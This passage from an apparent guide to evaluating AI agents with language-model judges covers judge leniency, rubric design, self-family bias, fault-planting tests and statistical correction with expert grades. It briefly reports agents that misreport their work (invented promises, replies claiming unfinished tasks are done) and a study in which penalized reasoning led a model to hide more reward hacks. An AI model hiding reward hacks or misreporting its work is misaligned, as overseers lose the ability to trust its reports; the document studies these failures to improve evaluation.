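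In other studies the judges are too lenient. Every judge tested for *Idea2Plan* wrongly passed more items than it wrongly failed. Two people agreed on the same questions with a kappa of 0.768. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated company, shows how overall agreement can hide this leniency. Its judge agreed with human reviewers on 92.9% of 1,622 checks, with a kappa of 0.70, and the two passed similar shares of the checks, about 87% for the judge and 86% for the reviewers. But the judge passed 29.5% of the 234 checks that a reviewer failed, and failed only 3.3% of the checks that a reviewer passed.

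The two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out over single checks, because passes were much more common than failures, but not over whole runs, where one failed check fails the run. Of 150 runs, the judge passed 5.3% that the reviewers failed and failed none that they passed, so its success rate was 5.3 percentage points too high.

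## Setting up a language-model judge and testing it

A judge's performance depends on its model and on the evaluator's choices about what it reads, whether it answers one question or many, and whether it can inspect the files or database the agent worked on. Published studies give some guidance on each choice, but results vary so much between tasks that every judge needs its own test. A good way to test a judge is to plant known faults in correct runs and count how many it finds.

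### What the judge reads

A judge can read the agent's final reply, the steps of the run, the final state of the environment, or any combination of these. The reply alone is rarely enough, since it can read the same whether or not the agent checked eligibility before paying a refund. The steps may not be enough either, because a transcript doesn't always record what happened to a file or a database. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for letting judges gather evidence themselves. Where code can compare the database before and after the run, it is cheaper to give the judge the list of changes, as *MM-ToolSandBox* does.

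Giving a judge more input does not always improve its verdicts. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by smartphone agents on 289 tasks in 59 apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run a success or a failure and resolved disagreements through discussion. The team then tested six judging methods with each of five models. One method was their own simple judge, which reads the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run.

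When this judge was given only the last screenshot, it was right on 80.5% to 85.5% of runs, depending on the model. Increasing the number to 48 screenshots raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, presumably because the last screen often doesn't show what the agent did earlier. But using still more screenshots at a lower resolution made the judge less accurate. For the same total number of pixels, GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 and 86.7% with 192. In a test with three screenshots, adding the agent's written reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points but did not raise Qwen2.5-VL-72B's.

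Penalizing an agent during training for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to a judge. In a small training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to reward hacking (scoring well without really doing the task) fell by 61%, while the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

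Judges can also be less accurate on long runs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a test of judges for tool-using agents, found that accuracy was fairly stable up to 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest when a judge had to compare two whole runs, which doubles the input. Newer models appear to handle long inputs better, since the best OSWorld-Pro judge came close to human agreement on completed subgoals with inputs of about 145,000 tokens. An evaluator using an older or smaller model to judge long runs should still grade one run at a time and check whether accuracy falls with length.

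### One rubric or many criteria

An evaluator can ask a judge for one overall score or for a separate score on each criterion. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compares a single plain rubric with four more elaborate methods. It tests them on school essays, biology answers, responses to harmful requests, and the logs of agents that order DNA through a supplier's software. Experts had already scored all of this material. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1. The error is the average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale, and a dash means the researchers did not try the method.

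| Method | Essays | Biology answers | Harmful requests | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rubric, one request | 13.4% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| A separate yes-or-no request for each required item | – | 14.4% | – | 8.6% |
| Weighted subcriteria that a model derives from the rubric | 13.6% | – | 23.5% | – |
| A longer rubric that a model writes from the original | 13.1% | 12.9% | 43.6% | 13.3% |
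| Instructions that software tunes on artificial examples | 20.2% | 12.2% | 46.9% | 18.8% |

The single rubric was best or nearly best every time. Its lead was mostly too small to matter on essays and biology answers, but on the other two sets some of the elaborate methods made grading clearly worse. With the tuned instructions, four of the five models had the same error on the agent logs, 18.8%. Those four most likely gave identical scores, and perhaps gave every log the same score.

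In RAND's headline result, the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 points. The comparison was with weaker models using the same kind of rubric, so the figure reflects the models more than the method. The evidence on agents is also thin, with 70 logs, each scored by one expert. The models were old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and none were reasoning models.

Separate requests did help the smaller models on the biology answers, which had up to 22 required items each. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%. Dev and colleagues suggest small models have trouble handling many criteria at once.

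The smartphone study also favours simplicity. This table shows how often each method agreed with the human label:

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge: actions and up to 48 screenshots | 85.7% | 90.8% | 90.9% | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| All screenshots with taps marked, and detailed guidelines | 80.1% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 82.2% | 84.7% |
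| Last screenshot and a summary of the steps, with four questions | 84.9% | 82.8% | 89.3% | 86.1% | 87.2% |
| Actions and screen contents as text | 84.6% | 88.2% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Subgoals that the model writes and then checks one by one | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.7% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Last screenshot and its contents as text | 81.5% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 78.1% | 78.4% |

In 25 comparisons with the other methods, the simple judge was clearly more accurate in 15 and clearly less accurate in none. With GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens per run, compared with 21,900 for the method with detailed guidelines and 18,800 for the one with subgoals. These results may slightly favor the simple judge, because the researchers designed it for this test and had to adapt the other methods. For example, one of them normally also uses notes on each task, which exist only for its own benchmark.

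Neither study rules out splitting a long run into subgoals. In the smartphone study, the model had to invent the subgoals, and a wrong or missing subgoal can make the verdict wrong. The OSWorld-Pro judge avoided this risk because its subgoals came with the tasks. Subgoals also show how far a failed run got.

Separate questions might also reduce a common kind of leniency. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at 78 runs that Qwen misjudged under at least four of the five older methods. In 54, Qwen had overlooked a condition in the task (such as finding the *nearest* car park) or accepted partly finished work. Using a separate question about each condition seems likely to catch some of these errors, though nobody tested that here.

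A reasonable default is to give the judge one plain rubric for short tasks and a prepared list of subgoals for long runs. In both cases, the judge needs an "Unknown" option for when the evidence is insufficient. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends this option and revising the judge's instructions until its verdicts match those of experts.

### Which model to use

The smartphone results suggest avoiding bad methods first and then paying for a good model. Switching models changed a method's accuracy by 5.6 to 10.5 points. Across the whole table, the choice of method explains 49% of the variation and the choice of model explains 21%. Without the two weakest methods (the last two in the table), method explains only 11% and model explains 49%.

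Models also differ in whether they tend to pass bad runs or fail good ones. Among the runs that at least four of the five older methods got wrong, GPT-5-mini's errors were mostly good runs marked as failures (30 of 48), while Qwen's were nearly all bad runs marked as successes (71 of 78). Switching from GPT-5-mini to Qwen could therefore make the measured success rate jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

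A judge used to rank agents should be about equally good at recognizing successes and failures. Wang, Gu and colleagues checked how closely the agent ranking from each of the 30 combinations of method and model matched the human ranking. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and on failures, predicted this match well, with a correlation of 0.87. Precision, here the share of the judge's passes that people confirm, had a correlation of 0.00 with the match. A judge can have high precision just by passing very few runs.

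A published comparison is good enough for shortlisting judges. When the researchers picked the best of the 30 judges on five sources of tasks and tested it on the sixth, it ranked between first and ninth and was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge there. The choice of judge matters less for narrow questions. In *WorldBench* (2026), the three models that graded agents' emails and notes agreed with one another on 94.1% of items, and each ranked the agents in the same order as people did.

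### Judges that inspect the environment

Some judges can run the agent's code, query the database or open the files. This should help when the transcript leaves out a fact needed for the verdict, and it did help in the 2024 study of coding agents by Zhuge and colleagues. In a comparison of five such judges on three benchmarks by You and colleagues, the improvements over ordinary judges were uneven. However, those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers and may not reward gathering evidence.

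A judge with access to the evidence can still disregard it. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on five sets of tasks where code could establish the right verdict. Each judge had tools for checking the agent's work and graded every run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a false note saying that an earlier review had reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge grade the run three more times.

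The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks, and it overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on every set. Even a casual, uncertain remark overturned about one in ten. On four of the five sets, the judges were more easily swayed to fail good work than to pass bad work.

The two Claude judges gave in to the note more often on runs they had investigated for longer, while the two open-weight judges gave in less often on such runs. Another group of models compared each overturned verdict with the judge's original reading. They classified 67% of one Claude judge's harmful changes and 75% of the other's as cases in which the judge had checked the work, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note.

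Such notes occur in ordinary use. A cheap judge may screen the runs first and pass its verdict to a stronger one, or a human reviewer may leave a comment in the file. Brown and colleagues tried four safeguards with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| An instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
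| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| A second pass that reviews every failing verdict | 16% | 29% |

The second column of figures is included because the note always contradicted the judge, so it was right whenever the judge was wrong. The simple instruction prevented most of the harm but also most of the benefit. The researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note they would use, so it may work less well in practice. An evaluator can usually avoid the trade-off by keeping earlier verdicts out of the judge's input and comparing them with the judge's verdict afterwards.

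### Planting faults at a refund desk

Testing a judge requires runs with known faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted the faults instead of having experts search for them in real runs.

The test simulates a refund desk with seven tools and a written procedure. A fixed script plays the agent and always follows the procedure. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, pays the authorized amount or passes the case to a human, and replies. To make each faulty run, Mohammadi made a single change to a correct run and replayed it so that the tool results matched the changed calls. The test has 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault, and 100 clean ones.

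Qwen2.5 14B, a small model, judged all 400 runs in two ways. As a reply-only judge, it saw the customer's request and the agent's final reply. As a step judge, it saw the whole run and had instructions to check each step against the procedure. Three measures describe the results:

sensitivity = faulty runs flagged / all faulty runs

specificity = clean runs not flagged / all clean runs

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

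Sensitivity alone is easy to misread, because a judge that flags every run scores 100%. With the step judge's instructions, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, which gave it a sensitivity of 99%, a specificity of 0% and a paired discrimination of about zero.

| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: sensitivity | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step judge: sensitivity | Step judge: paired discrimination |
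|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pays without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pays the wrong amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

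(The paired figures cover the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 clean ones.)

The reply-only judge could not detect refunds paid without an eligibility check, because the replies were identical to those in the clean runs. It flagged three quarters of these refunds, but it flagged the clean originals just as often, so its paired discrimination is zero.

The 74% comes from the judge's tendency to flag replies that announced a refund, even in clean runs. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds and 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent rightly passed on an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. An agent can skip the check before a refund only if it pays one, so every run with this fault was of the kind the judge tended to flag anyway.

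The step judge flagged every fault of the four kinds that leave the reply unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs, but it missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. In one run, the agent told the customer it had also cancelled a subscription, which nothing in the run supported. The judge went through all the steps, found them in order and approved the run with 92% confidence. Of the four invented sentences Mohammadi used, the judge caught one, about a voucher, all eight times and the other three only once in 42 runs, so its 18% detection rate for invented promises depends heavily on wording. Evaluators shouldn't assume that a judge with access to the steps also checks the reply against them.

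The two judges differed in both their instructions and what they read, so Mohammadi ran a second experiment to separate the two effects. When the judge saw all the steps but was asked only about the reply, its paired discrimination on the four hidden kinds of fault was 0.69. It still caught every refund that was unchecked or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 lookups of invented products and 6 of 50 repeated order lookups. When it was told to check each step but saw only the reply, it scored about zero. The judge therefore needs the steps to find these faults, and clear instructions help it find more of them. Asking only about the reply did not solve the problem of invented promises. Paired discrimination on those rose from 0.18 to 0.26, which could be chance.

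Eight simple rules in code did some of the same work for free. They caught every fault of four kinds with no false alarms, but missed the repeated lookups and the invented promises. Mohammadi later added a rule that requires the script's exact sequence of steps. It caught all 50 repeated lookups, but when a real model worked the desk, it also flagged 27 of 47 runs that the other rules had passed, which is a common problem with grading against one fixed sequence. It makes sense to use code for whatever it can check without a fixed sequence, and the judge for the rest.

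### How far planted faults resemble real ones

Planted faults are easier to recognize than real ones, so a judge will probably do worse in use than in the test. Mohammadi checked this by running Qwen2.5 14B as the refund desk agent 60 times. Code found faults in 13 of the runs, all cases of stopping too early. The step judge flagged only six of the 13, although in the same session it had caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order, but its reply read as if it had settled the matter. The planted early stops ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the request, which made them much easier to recognize as unfinished.

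The results also come from one simulated desk and two small models, and a current frontier model would probably catch more of the invented promises. But no model could fix the reply-only judge's zeros, because a judge that sees only the request and the reply has the same information about the faulty run and its clean original, and so cannot tell them apart.

### Why 100 clean runs are not enough

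The step judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, which sounds like proof that its alarms can be trusted. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of 3.6% would still get through 100 clean runs without one about 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 3.6%. Whether 3.6% is a lot depends on how rare faults are. If *f* is the share of runs that are faulty, then:

share of alarms that are right = *f* × sensitivity / (*f* × sensitivity + (1 − *f*) × (1 − specificity))

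Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs, of which 5% are faulty. With a sensitivity of 86%, the judge catches 43 of the 50 faulty runs. At a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, it also flags 34 of the 950 clean ones. About 45% of these 77 alarms are wrong. The reply-only judge, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 67%, would raise about 344 alarms, of which only 31 would be right.

The problem is much smaller when faults are common. If half of the runs were faulty, only about 4% of the step judge's alarms would be wrong, even at the higher false-alarm rate. A judge can therefore do well on a benchmark with many failures and still raise too many false alarms in a service that rarely fails.

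To be confident that at least 90% of alarms are right when 5% of runs are faulty, the evaluator would need about 735 clean runs without a single false alarm. A script can easily produce that many. Confirming that 735 real runs were clean would take about 135 hours, at the 11 minutes per run that Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed. Having an expert read all 77 alarms instead would take about 14 hours and would show directly how many were wrong. This wouldn't show what the judge missed, so the expert should also read a random sample of the runs that the judge passed.

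### Preference for longer runs

A judge that prefers long runs would reward the waste that an efficiency evaluation is meant to find. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing for this preference by adding redundant steps to a correct run and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version. KC calls the preference trajectory-length bias but reports measurements only for ordinary text. In those tests, a 7B model preferred a padded answer to the original in 3 of 40 comparisons in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi. The samples are too small to conclude much about the languages, and the results may not hold for agents.

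For agents, *Aligning Agents via Planning* describes a related "effort bias", in which judges treat more tool use as more helpful even when the extra calls are irrelevant. But *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found no preference for longer traces in a judge that compared pairs of reasoning traces. The winning trace was the longer one in 48% of one system's wins and 42% of the other's. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias of the particular judge and can't just subtract a standard amount.

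Judges that compare two runs can also change their verdict when the order of the runs is swapped. In the English part of KC's test, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 63% of pairs. It had a slight overall preference for one position, so most of the changes look like noise. A simple remedy is to show each pair in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

### Favouring the judge's own model family

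Several studies find that models favour their own family when grading. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, all four judges favoured service agents from their own family, though GPT-5 did so the least.

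A raw gap of this kind doesn't prove bias, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, because a model's own family may really have done better work. A fairer measure compares two judges on the same runs:

family bias = (judge A's score − judge B's score, for family A's agents) − (judge A's score − judge B's score, for other agents)

Suppose judge A gives its own family's agents an average of 6.0 out of 7 and judge B gives them 5.0. For the other agents, judge A gives 5.0 and judge B gives 4.75. Judge A scores its own family 1.0 point higher than judge B does, but scores the others only 0.25 points higher, so the bias is 0.75 points. Subtracting one judge's scores from the other's cancels out the real quality of the work. If the other agents belong to judge B's family, however, we can't tell from this figure which judge is biased.

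*GAUGE* (2026) found a bias of 0.75 points on a 7-point scale when it compared a Claude judge with a GPT judge on agents that carry out tasks for users. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. The bias would matter more to someone who requires a minimum score than to someone choosing the best of several agents, unless the top agents have similar scores.

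The smartphone study found no such leniency. The Qwen judge was harsher on its own family, wrongly passing that family's failed runs 8.8 points less often than the comparison would predict. GPT-5-mini wrongly passed its own family's failed runs 2.1 points more often than predicted, which could easily be chance. This may be because the judges were deciding from screenshots whether an agent had completed a task, which leaves less room for taste than scoring quality does. Using a judge from a family that isn't among the agents avoids this possible bias. When that is impossible, comparing the judge's verdicts with those of a second judge from another family can at least measure it.

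### A test routine

A judge's verdicts can change even when its instructions stay the same. Two months after the first test, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same model, instructions and runs, but on a newer version of the software that serves the model. It gave the same verdict on only 289 of the 400 runs. Its sensitivity to the four hidden kinds of fault fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. The step judge repeated its verdict on 392 runs.

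Repeating the test is cheap once the faulty runs exist. The step judge took about 10 seconds per run on one workstation, or 70 minutes for all 400. A routine could look like this:

1. Record the judge's model version, serving software, settings, instructions and inputs.
2. Collect correct runs from every kind of task, and plant one fault in a copy of each. Replay the changed runs so that the tool results fit. Include faults that appear only in the reply, in several different wordings.
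3. Note whether each fault changes anything the judge can see. If it doesn't, give the judge more to read or leave that fault to code.
4. Run the judge on the faulty copies and their clean originals, and report sensitivity, specificity and paired discrimination for each kind of fault.
5. Work out the share of false alarms at the fault rate expected in use, with the top of the interval for the false-alarm rate as well as the measured value.
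6. Grade a sample again to see how often the verdict changes. Then repeat it with redundant steps added, with any pairs in reverse order, and with a judge from another model family.
7. Have an expert read the judge's alarms on real runs and a random sample of the runs it passed. Add any new kind of fault to the planted set.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 6 whenever the judge's model, software or instructions change. When the agent or its harness changes, start again from step 2, because a new agent may fail in ways that the old faults don't cover.

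## Combining a few expert grades with many judge grades

A judge tends to err in the same direction, so having it grade more runs doesn't average out its mistakes. Judge correction uses a small number of expert grades to remove this bias. The judge grades every run, experts grade a random sample of them, and the evaluator uses the sample to correct the judge's average. The method treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so it can't correct the experts' mistakes.

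### Adding the average difference

Suppose an agent has handled 2,000 refund requests and the judge passes 70% of the runs. Experts then grade 100 of them, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 62 | 9 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 27 |

The judge passes 71 of the 100 runs and the experts pass 64, so the judge is too generous by 7 percentage points. The evaluator applies this difference to the judge's average:

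corrected success rate = judge's average over all runs + average of (expert grade − judge grade) in the sample

This gives 70% − 7% = 63%. The estimate is one point below the experts' 64% because the judge passed 71% of the sample but 70% of all the runs, which suggests the sample was slightly easier than the rest.

The standard error has two parts. Let *A* be the variance of the judge's grades, *D* the variance of the differences, *N* the number of judged runs and *n* the number of expert grades. Then:

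standard error = √(*A*/*N* + *D*/*n*)

*A* is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The difference is −1 for nine runs, +1 for two and 0 for the other 89, so *D* is 0.11 − 0.07², or 0.105. The standard error is therefore √(0.21/2,000 + 0.105/100), or 3.4 points. The expert grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.64 × 0.36/100), or 4.8 points. Getting that down to 3.4 would take about 200 expert grades, so using the judge halves the number needed.

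The saving comes from the agreement between the judge and the experts. Most differences are zero, so they vary less than the expert grades themselves, which have a variance of 0.23. With a judge that passed runs at random, the differences would vary more than the expert grades, and the correction would be worse than ignoring the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version with a weight, λ, that avoids this:

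estimate = experts' average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all runs − judge's average in the sample)

When λ is 1, this is the same estimate as before, and when λ is 0, the judge's grades have no effect. The best λ is roughly the covariance of the two sets of grades divided by the variance of the judge's grades. In the refund example, it is about 0.77. With that value, the estimate stays at 63% and the standard error falls to 3.2 points, about what 220 expert grades would give without the judge.

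The simple correction gives a 95% interval of 56% to 70%. Without correction, the judge's 2,000 verdicts would give a much narrower interval, 68% to 72%, which is probably wrong.

### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sample to estimate the judge's two error rates. It counts a pass as the positive result, so sensitivity is the share of good runs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad runs that it fails. The two meanings are swapped in a test for planted faults. In the refund sample, sensitivity is 62/64 (96.9%) and specificity is 27/36 (75%).

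If *p* is the true success rate, the judge passes most of the good runs and some of the bad ones:

judge's pass rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund runs this is (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.969 + 0.75 − 1), or 62.6%. The estimate is almost the same as before, but its standard error is 4.4 points, only slightly smaller than with expert grades alone. The formula uses the sample only to estimate how often the judge errs. It does not use the fact that experts passed 64% of a random selection of runs.

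This becomes an advantage when the sample isn't random. If experts graded an earlier batch in which far more runs failed, the average difference from that batch would be misleading, but the two error rates may still apply. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this on comparisons of chat answers, where the true rate was about 51%. When they corrected the judge with a sample in which the rate was 30%, their own method, which relies on average differences, was off by 14 points, while Lee and colleagues' method was off by less than one. When the sample matched the test data, their own method was more accurate, with a typical error of 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Lee and colleagues' method.

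Lee and colleagues also show how to choose the mix of good and bad runs that gives the smallest error. For the refund judge, using 60 bad runs and 40 good ones would reduce the standard error from 4.4 to 4.0 points. Evaluators can only choose the mix if they know the right verdicts beforehand, as with planted faults, which are easier for judges to catch than real ones. Picking runs that the judge marked as failures instead would distort both error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into the estimate, and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

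The formula for the judge's pass rate also shows that the judge's bias depends on the agent's true success rate. With these error rates, an agent that succeeds on 40% of runs would score 54%, while one that succeeds on 95% would score 93%. A true gap of ten points between two agents would shrink to about seven. Subtracting the same 7 points from every agent's score would therefore be wrong.

### Splitting a budget between runs and experts

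More judged runs reduce the first part of the standard error, and more expert grades reduce the second. Let *c* be the cost of a judged run and *e* the cost of an expert grade. An extra dollar spent on judged runs reduces the variance by about *A*/(*cN*²), and an extra dollar spent on experts reduces it by about *D*/(*en*²). The budget is well divided when the two are equal, because otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. Setting them equal gives:

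*n*/*N* = √((*c* × *D*) / (*e* × *A*))

Suppose a judged run costs $4, including the cost of running the agent, and an expert grade costs $320, which is about the OSWorld-Pro figure at $20 an hour. With the variances above, the ratio is √((4 × 0.105)/(320 × 0.21)), or about 8%, so experts should grade one run in every twelve or thirteen.

The share of runs that experts should grade depends on costs. It is 3.6% if the runs already exist and judging one costs 82 cents. It rises to 33% if an expert needs only 11 minutes per run and earns $100 an hour.

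An evaluator doesn't have to match the ratio exactly. The 2,000 judged runs and 100 expert grades cost $40,000 and give a standard error of 3.40 points. The best split of the same money, 1,365 judged runs and 108 expert grades, gives 3.36. Reaching this precision with experts alone would take about 200 grades and cost at least $64,000, so using the judge saves more than a third.

Landesberg and Narayan derive the same square-root rule and add an easy check. At the best split, the correction's share of the variance equals the experts' share of the budget. In the refund example, the correction accounts for 91% of the variance and experts for 80% of the spending, so a little more should go to experts. Landesberg and Narayan's main study was much further from the best split, with reference grades for 5% of the answers when about 17% was optimal under the rule.

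The evaluator has to estimate the variances before setting the ratio. A pilot of 30 to 50 expert grades gives a rough estimate, which is enough because a moderate error in the split does little harm. These grades can count towards the final sample if the evaluator chose the graded items at random.

### How much expert work a judge can save

Even with unlimited free judging, there is a limit to what a judge can add. Dorner and colleagues show that it depends on the correlation, *r*, between the judge's grades and the experts'. At best, 100 expert grades do the work of:

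100 / (1 − *r*²)

In the refund sample, *r* is 0.76, so the limit is about 240.

Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, whatever method the evaluator uses to remove the judge's bias. For pass-or-fail grading, this limit applies when the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the agent succeeds. If an agent fails 5 runs in 100 and the judge gets 5 verdicts in 100 wrong, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are failures, so its verdicts provide little information about the number of failures.

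A judge can therefore become less useful as agents improve. The table applies the formula to the refund judge, assuming its sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

| Agent's true success rate | Share of the judge's verdicts that are right | 100 expert grades do the work of at most |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 89% | 240 |
| 90% | 95% | 200 |
| 95% | 96% | 160 |
| 98% | 96% | 130 |

The judge's accuracy rises down the table, but it saves less and less, because high agreement is easy when nearly every run succeeds.

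The limit already matters for current agents. The best OSWorld-Pro judge agreed with people on 94.1% of subgoals, and the best agents completed about 93% of the possible subgoals. If the judge is equally accurate on those agents' runs, using it can save little more than half the expert grades.

In experiments with exam questions and chat answers, Dorner and colleagues found larger savings only when the strongest models of 2024 judged much weaker ones. To grade an exam answer, the judge has to answer the question itself, so its accuracy as a judge is close to its accuracy on the exam. Grading an agent can be easier than doing the agent's task. For example, a model given a list of database changes may be able to judge whether a refund was correct even if it often fails to handle refunds itself.

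High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. If a judge agrees with experts on 89% of runs, the score it gives an agent can be up to 11 points too high or too low, and the error can differ between agents. Dorner and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a weak model grades several stronger ones on two-option questions by comparing their answers with its own. The stronger models are right wherever the weak one is, so they lose points only when they correct its mistakes. The best model corrects the most mistakes and therefore gets the lowest score.

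### Where a saving of 14 times comes from

Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving. They collected answers from five systems based on Llama models to about 5,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. One system was instructed to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, scored every answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per grade, was the reference grader.

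The method fits a curve that converts the judge's score into the expected reference score. The curve can also account for answer length, to correct for any preference for longer answers. The method then adds the average remaining difference, as in the refund example.

Having GPT-5 grade all 25,000 answers would have cost $55. Using the cheap judge for all of them and GPT-5 for 250 cost $4.05, about 14 times less, and ranked 99% of system pairs correctly. The cost fell by a factor of 8.8 for a single system, and by a factor of 3.5 when GPT-5 graded 25% of the answers.

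In the same study, the judge's uncorrected averages were off by about 8 points out of 100, but their standard errors were only about 0.4 points. In 50 repetitions with different random samples, the uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value. When the scores were corrected but the fitted curve was treated as exact, the intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve on many random resamples of the data and including the resulting variation in the interval raised this to about 95%. For the refund runs, treating the 7-point correction as exact would have shrunk the standard error from 3.4 points to 1.0.

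The 14-fold saving and the two-fold limit can both be right because they concern different quantities. Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert labels are needed for a given precision. Landesberg and Narayan compare their cost with that of grading every answer, which is far more than most evaluators would do. Having GPT-5 grade a random 5% of the answers, with no judge, would have cost $2.75, a twentieth of the cost of grading them all. The estimates would have been less precise, but most of the 14-fold saving comes from using fewer reference grades, not from the judge.

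The 250 reference grades also came from a single system, and the researchers reused the resulting curve for the other four. This saves money if the judge errs in the same way on all five systems, but that has to be checked. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 reference grades per system for this check, which are not included in the $4.05. Including them for the other four systems would reduce the saving to between 9.5 and 12 times.

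Ranking these five systems was also fairly easy. Averaged over all sample sizes, the raw judge scores put 91% of pairs in the right order, and the best corrected scores did so for 94%. The correction mattered much more for the scores themselves than for the ranking.

For evaluating agents, the study's main limitation is that its reference grader, GPT-5, was also a model. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the judge and comes from the same company, so both may miss problems that a human expert would notice. The study shows that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's grades on chat answers, but it doesn't show that a judge can predict an expert's verdict on a run with dozens of tool calls.

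### Why more judges don't replace experts

If one judge makes mistakes, averaging several might seem to remove the need for experts. This works only if the judges make different mistakes. If *k* judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average error, as a share of one judge's, is:

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*

When *ρ* is 0.4, ten judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, 32 are worth 2.4, and no number is worth more than 2.5.

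Real panels show a similar pattern. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models answer questions about how sentences relate to each other, which many people had already labelled. The whole panel reproduced the overall spread of human answers as accurately as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human labels would on the three sets of questions. They project that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. When they counted only right and wrong answers, the 32 judges were worth about two independent votes.

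These were short questions with ordinary human labels, so the exact numbers won't carry over to agents, but judges grading agents are likely to share errors too. If an agent's closing message confidently claims work it didn't do and every judge believes it, the panel will be unanimous but wrong, and only an outside check will reveal the error.

The choice of judges can matter more than their number. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate individual judges and replaced at most two of them. This made the panel's errors more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the new members ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. The judges they replaced had mostly made the same mistakes as the others.

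A panel can still be useful within judge correction. The evaluator treats the panel's average as the judge's grade and has experts grade a random sample as before. If the panel's grades are closer to the experts' than a single judge's are, the differences vary less and the estimate improves. The evaluator can easily use the sample to check whether the improvement is worth the extra judging cost.

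### Spending judge queries where scores vary

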